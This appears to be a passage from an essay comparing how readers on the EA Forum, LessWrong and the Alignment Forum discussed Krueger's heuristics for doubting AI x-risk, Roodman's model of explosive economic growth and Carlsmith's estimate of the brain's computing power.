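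Sarah (2025), who ran CEA's online team, reported that EA Forum usage fell throughout 2024 and then levelled off. A commenter estimated that all users together spent around 240 hours a day reading and writing there. In *Moving on from the EA Forum* (2026), Sarah announced that she had left for 80,000 Hours and handed the site to Toby Tremlett. She had come to think that the Forum needed a steadier supply of good writing from a small group of strong contributors, and said she would prefer a smaller, healthier community to a larger one that was more like the rest of the internet.

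## What readers said about the same text on different forums

Readers on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum also discussed three of the works Gertler crossposted in 2020, or summaries of them, which allows some comparison between the forums. The three works are Krueger's essay, Roodman's model of economic growth and Carlsmith's report on the brain.

### Krueger's eight heuristics

Krueger says nobody has time to examine every alarming claim, so machine learning researchers have to rely on heuristics, quick rules that usually separate good arguments from bad ones, to decide whether to listen to the case for AI x-risk at all. He thinks the case fails many rules that are accurate in general, which can make its supporters look at first like people who believe the earth is flat. He doesn't conclude that the sceptics are right. He thinks researchers shouldn't refuse to consider a well-made case from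 someone they respect, but he is unsure whether they owe it any attention if they have only seen a few headlines about Elon Musk.

His list has eight entries. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who ran the weekly Alignment Newsletter, wrote on the Alignment Forum that six of them made him "distinctly more skeptical". He found those six compelling even though he knew the arguments for AI x-risk well.

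| Heuristic | Reasoning | Compelling to Shah |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders, not experts | Only non-experts such as Musk and Stephen Hawking are worried | no |
| Poor track record | People have predicted doom from every new technology, and the world got better | yes |
| No concrete threat model | Nobody can explain well how the disaster would happen | yes |
| Science fiction | The idea came from Hollywood, which wants to entertain | no |
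| Not testable | No experiment could prove the belief false | yes |
| Too extreme | Reality is usually duller than extreme predictions | yes |
| No basis in experience | The AI systems I train are stupid | yes |
| Too far off | Nobody can foresee the specific problems of future systems, so work should wait | yes |

By 2026, the appeal to personal experience is no longer a good argument, because AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and leading AI researchers share the concern. The poor record of past doomsayers and the suspicion of extreme predictions are still reasons for some doubt, because progress in AI doesn't by itself show that AI will kill anyone.

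Krueger had asked for additions, and Alignment Forum readers suggested two. One was that believing in AI x-risk "makes me the bad guy". A researcher's job provides income, status and much of their sense of self, and dismissing the argument is easier than accepting that the job endangers people. Someone replied that this didn't belong on a list of good heuristics, which seems right, because a motive for disbelieving a claim is no reason to think it false. The other was that worrying about AI x-risk in public is weird, and most people can only get away with being weird about a few things.

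Much of the thread was about which experts to cite. One reader offered a list from 2016 that included Stuart Russell, Shane Legg of DeepMind and Ilya Sutskever, then at OpenAI. That reader now thought it more useful to describe what each person believed, alongside the views of equally prominent computer scientists who found the worry silly. Another pointed to the Asilomar principles, a statement signed by many AI experts with five items on advanced AI and existential risk, but conceded that its wording was too weak to count as voicing concern. A third reader said naming Russell was usually enough. Someone else had met people who dismissed a long list of concerned experts one by one.

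Most of these Alignment Forum readers were working out how to get sceptics to listen. EA Forum readers argued about whether Krueger had treated the sceptics fairly. Geoffrey Irving, who leads a safety team at DeepMind according to his profile, complained that some of the entries were deliberate strawmen. One example was the claim that only outsiders were worried, which Krueger did not believe. Irving described himself as one of the more senior researchers on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and said that posts like this mostly put him off joining such discussions. He was also bothered by what he saw as mockery. People worried about AI could conclude from the list that sceptics have bad arguments, while sceptics could see that some of the arguments have stronger versions, and neither side would want to talk further.

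Krueger's "not testable" entry combines two objections that another EA Forum reader separated, and a fairer entry might do the same. The first is the serious practical objection that good research needs quick feedback, which is hard to get on a problem that allows only one attempt. This had kept the reader away from AGI safety for years, and they still considered it a major difficulty. The second is that people should trust only what experiments have confirmed. Nobody could follow that rule consistently, because some claims are about the future and some tests would be ruinous.

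A commenter who appears to be Gertler shared the annoyance and wrote that he "wouldn't have used the word 'Good' in the title" if Krueger hadn't. But he defended the list, arguing that even the strawmen describe what many people believe and that simple versions are easier to keep in mind. He added that Krueger could have kept the entries simple with less strawmanning. He didn't address whether the case for AI x-risk is correct, so the comment is evidence of his view of the essay but not of his view of the risk.

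The sites differed less than they appear to in these threads, because a LessWrong reader had also objected to the presentation. That reader wanted a more cautious title and thought Krueger's caveat, that many of these reactions rest on misunderstandings, should come before the list. The reader cited psychological experiments in which warning people about misinformation reduced its influence without removing it. They also called the Hollywood entry simply false, since the mathematician I. J. Good had written in 1959 that an "intelligence explosion" might end in utopia or extermination. The comment appeared on LessWrong but not on the Alignment Forum, and the reader later pasted it under Gertler's copy.

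Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, has since come closer to what Irving asked for. She sets out the case in steps, then looks for flaws in it. The first step is that superhuman AI systems would probably be goal-directed, and she gives three reasons to expect this, including that such systems are likely to be economically valuable. A sceptic can reject a particular step of her outline, whereas Krueger's list consists mainly of reasons not to examine the argument at all.

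### Roodman's model of economic growth

Roodman's essay for Open Philanthropy covers gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, from 10,000 BCE to 2019. His estimates, in 1990 dollars, rise from $1.6 billion (four million people living on $400 a year each) to $73.6 trillion.

An economy that grows exponentially takes the same time to double, however large it gets. Roodman found that the world economy has tended to double faster as it has grown. The simplest model of this kind sets the growth rate equal to *sY*ᴮ, where *Y* is output and *s* and *B* are constants. If *B* is zero, growth is exponential. If *B* is greater than zero, growth speeds up as output rises, and output reaches infinity on a definite date. For example, if *B* is 1 and the first doubling takes 1,000 years, the next takes 500, the one after that 250, and so on, so infinitely many doublings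 take 2,000 years in total.

Roodman traced the acceleration to technology. In his example, an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it reinvests enough to double all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to four units. With four times as much to reinvest, the economy triples each input in the next generation, from two units to six, and output rises ninefold, to 36. A standard growth model by the economist Robert Solow avoids this acceleration by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate however rich the world becomes. Roodman considered that assumption implausible because richer societies spend more on research.

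Roodman added random shocks, to allow for events such as plagues and wars, only to the simpler model, in which output alone determines its own growth. Run forward from 2019, that model gave a 50% chance that output would become infinite by 2047, with a 95% confidence range of 16 years either way. Roodman took this as a sign that the human economy is unstable and might spike or plunge, though he didn't expect output to become infinite. He thought AI was the most plausible cause of another economic explosion. An earlier projection gave reason for caution. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population and, apparently as a joke, gave Friday 13 November 2026 as the date it would become infinite. Population growth instead peaked in 1968, though growth in total output has slowed less.

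Gertler's excerpt from the Open Philanthropy essay stops before the random shocks, the 2047 date and the model with natural resources. Two comments in the thread discuss that later material, so at least two readers followed the link. A user called Jc_Mourrat wrote the top-scoring comment after a self-described "relatively casual" look at the essay and a very small part of the technical paper. Mourrat argued that accelerating growth was no mystery, because more people produce more ideas, and more ideas allow faster growth. The economist Michael Kremer had shown in 1993 that this fits population data going back a million years, until rising incomes stopped leading to more children. Mourrat thought that models of early growth usually fail at some point and that adding randomness to one is common practice. Mourrat also thought Roodman had improved how to estimate the model but had offered no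 new insight into whether an explosion would come. Mourrat disliked the essay's allusions to Newton, Nobel prizes and "E = mc²" because they made an ordinary technique sound grander than it was.

Mourrat was largely right about the forecast. Roodman credited Kremer and conceded that randomness did not remove the impossible prediction. But Mourrat's comment omits another use of the random model, which let Roodman calculate how unusual each period was, given everything before it. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of what the model predicted from earlier history, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th. All four data points since 1990 were low. If the model were right, high and low results would be scattered at random, so the clusters show where it fails.

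A second commenter, alexrjl, was dismayed that almost nobody had discussed the end of the essay, where Roodman adds natural resources to his model. Sunlight slowly replenishes the resources and economic activity uses them up. Growth takes off, then resources and output collapse together. Alexrjl thought a community worried about existential risk should study this urgently. Roodman had called the scenario "one hopes, unrealistic", partly because the model fixes the rate at which production damages the environment, while real people can switch to cleaner energy. His result shows that growth of this kind can end in collapse, but not how likely that is.

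The other two comments brought in writing from elsewhere. One reader pasted Dylan Matthews's discussion from a Vox newsletter. Matthews admired the work but said he couldn't follow all the mathematics. He wrote that the trend implied near-infinite growth over "the next few thousand years", a far longer timescale than Roodman's result.

The other reader pasted the summary from the Alignment Newsletter, in which Nicholas Joseph had noticed the weakness that Mourrat missed. Joseph wrote that a good model may be wrong about one period but shouldn't keep being wrong in the same direction. He also noted that steady exponential growth fits the past 70 years quite well, and didn't know which trend to use for the future. Shah commented that explosive growth now seemed plausible to him, although some limit would eventually stop it. EA Forum readers could therefore read two specialists' reactions on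 the same page as Mourrat's without opening the newsletter. The newsletter issue was also on LessWrong, where some comments were about an unrelated question, whether a certain type of neural network can in principle carry out any computation.

In *Some thoughts on David Roodman’s model of economic growth*, Roodman's colleague Tom Davidson later asked how far to trust the forecast. To make it easier to check, he restated it as a 50% chance that the world economy will be growing by at least 30% a year by 2043. Standard projections put growth at about 3% or less. Davidson's 2021 report on AI and growth, which looks at possible paths to 2100, is now a better starting point than the 2020 essay.

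### Carlsmith's report on the brain

Carlsmith asked how much computing power would be enough to do any mental task that a human brain can do. He measured it in FLOP/s, the number of basic arithmetic operations a computer performs each second. The method he trusted most was to count the signals that pass between brain cells. A neuron sends an electrical impulse, or spike, which reaches other neurons through junctions called synapses. The central sum has two steps:

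- The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each neuron spikes about 0.1 to 1 times a second. This gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes through synapses per second.
- Each of these needs 1 to 100 operations to model, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

One operation is enough for a simple model of how a spike affects the next neuron, and the upper figure allows for complications. Counting by neuron, with about 10¹¹ neurons at 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s each, gives the same range. Carlsmith assumed that learning would fit within this range too, though he called it a significant source of uncertainty. He also guessed that the brain's other chemical and electrical signals would add little, mostly because they are slower, less precise or rarer.

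He compared the result with three other methods, all of which he trusted less:

| Method | Basis | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Count signals | spikes through synapses | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |
| Scale up from a part | retina, older estimate | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations per second |
| Scale up from a part | retina, neural network models | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s |
| Physical limits | the brain's 20 watts and the minimum energy needed to erase a bit | at most about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s |
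| Communication | comparison with a graphics chip | 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less |
| Communication | comparison with supercomputers | 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |

The limit from physics isn't strict, because the brain may not erase bits the way a digital computer does. Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s was more likely than not to be enough, with less than a 10% chance of needing more than 10²¹. These are estimates of what would be sufficient, and a cleverer design might need less.

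In 2020, a V100, a graphics chip that cost about $10,000, could perform up to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so ten of them would have reached Carlsmith's central figure for about $100,000. He warned that having the hardware didn't mean human-level AI was near, since someone would still have to create the software, and training an AI system takes far more computation than running it. His hardware comparisons are now out of date, since a single Nvidia H100, released in 2022, reaches roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at low precision. Cotra's 2020 forecast used his analysis as one input and also accounted for the computation needed for training. By 2026, what AI systems actually do is more direct evidence of how close they are to human ability than any count of synapses.

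Gertler's copy of Carlsmith's long summary got one comment, a planned summary for the Alignment Newsletter that the user abergal posted five days later. In it, abergal described the four methods accurately, praised the reasoning as "extremely legible and transparent" and found nothing to disagree with, but hadn't finished the full report. The comment included no questions for Carlsmith and got no replies.

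On LessWrong, where someone had posted the report's executive summary, a reader objected to measuring computation in FLOP/s because the figure depends too much on how a task is set up. For example, running the old video game Donkey Kong on its original hardware or through various kinds of emulator would take very different numbers of operations. The reader preferred to compare the structure of the computation: how many operations happen at the same time, how many must happen in sequence and how often the whole thing repeats. A human-sized brain at normal speed and a hamster's brain running 1,000 times faster might use similar FLOP/s, but nobody would expect them to have the same abilities.

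The hamster example is a good argument against treating FLOP/s as a measure of intelligence. It is a weaker argument against Carlsmith's conclusion, because he asked only whether a given number of FLOP/s would be enough with the right software, and he noted that memory and the speed of moving data also matter. Still, the LessWrong reader, unlike the EA Forum commenter, tested an assumption behind every figure in the report.

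### Why the threads are hard to compare

Krueger posted his own essay on the Alignment Forum and asked readers to help improve it, and they suggested additions. Gertler, who hadn't written the essay, later posted it to the EA Forum with a note pointing to the existing comments. EA Forum readers therefore had less reason to suggest improvements and could see that others had already done so. This alone could explain much of the difference between the threads.

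LessWrong had a shorter summary of Carlsmith's report than the EA Forum did, and only a newsletter's account of Roodman's essay. On the EA Forum, the excerpt from Roodman's essay drew more discussion than Carlsmith's much longer text, but the two also differed in subject, date and difficulty, so we can't tell from these posts whether excerpts or full copies work better.

The forums' readerships also overlap. Irving was a professional safety researcher writing on the EA Forum, and at least one person commented on Krueger's essay on both LessWrong and the EA Forum. The Alignment Newsletter appears in all three cases, and Shah's opinions appear in two. Most readers don't comment, so one comment on Carlsmith's report is weak evidence of what its other readers thought.

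EA Forum users may still have been interested in doubts about AI x-risk, despite the small threads. Three days before Gertler posted Krueger's essay, Ben Garfinkel invited questions on the forum about a podcast episode in which he had criticised the classic arguments for AI risk. His thread has 140 comments, compared with nine for Krueger's essay, although Garfinkel was there to answer questions.
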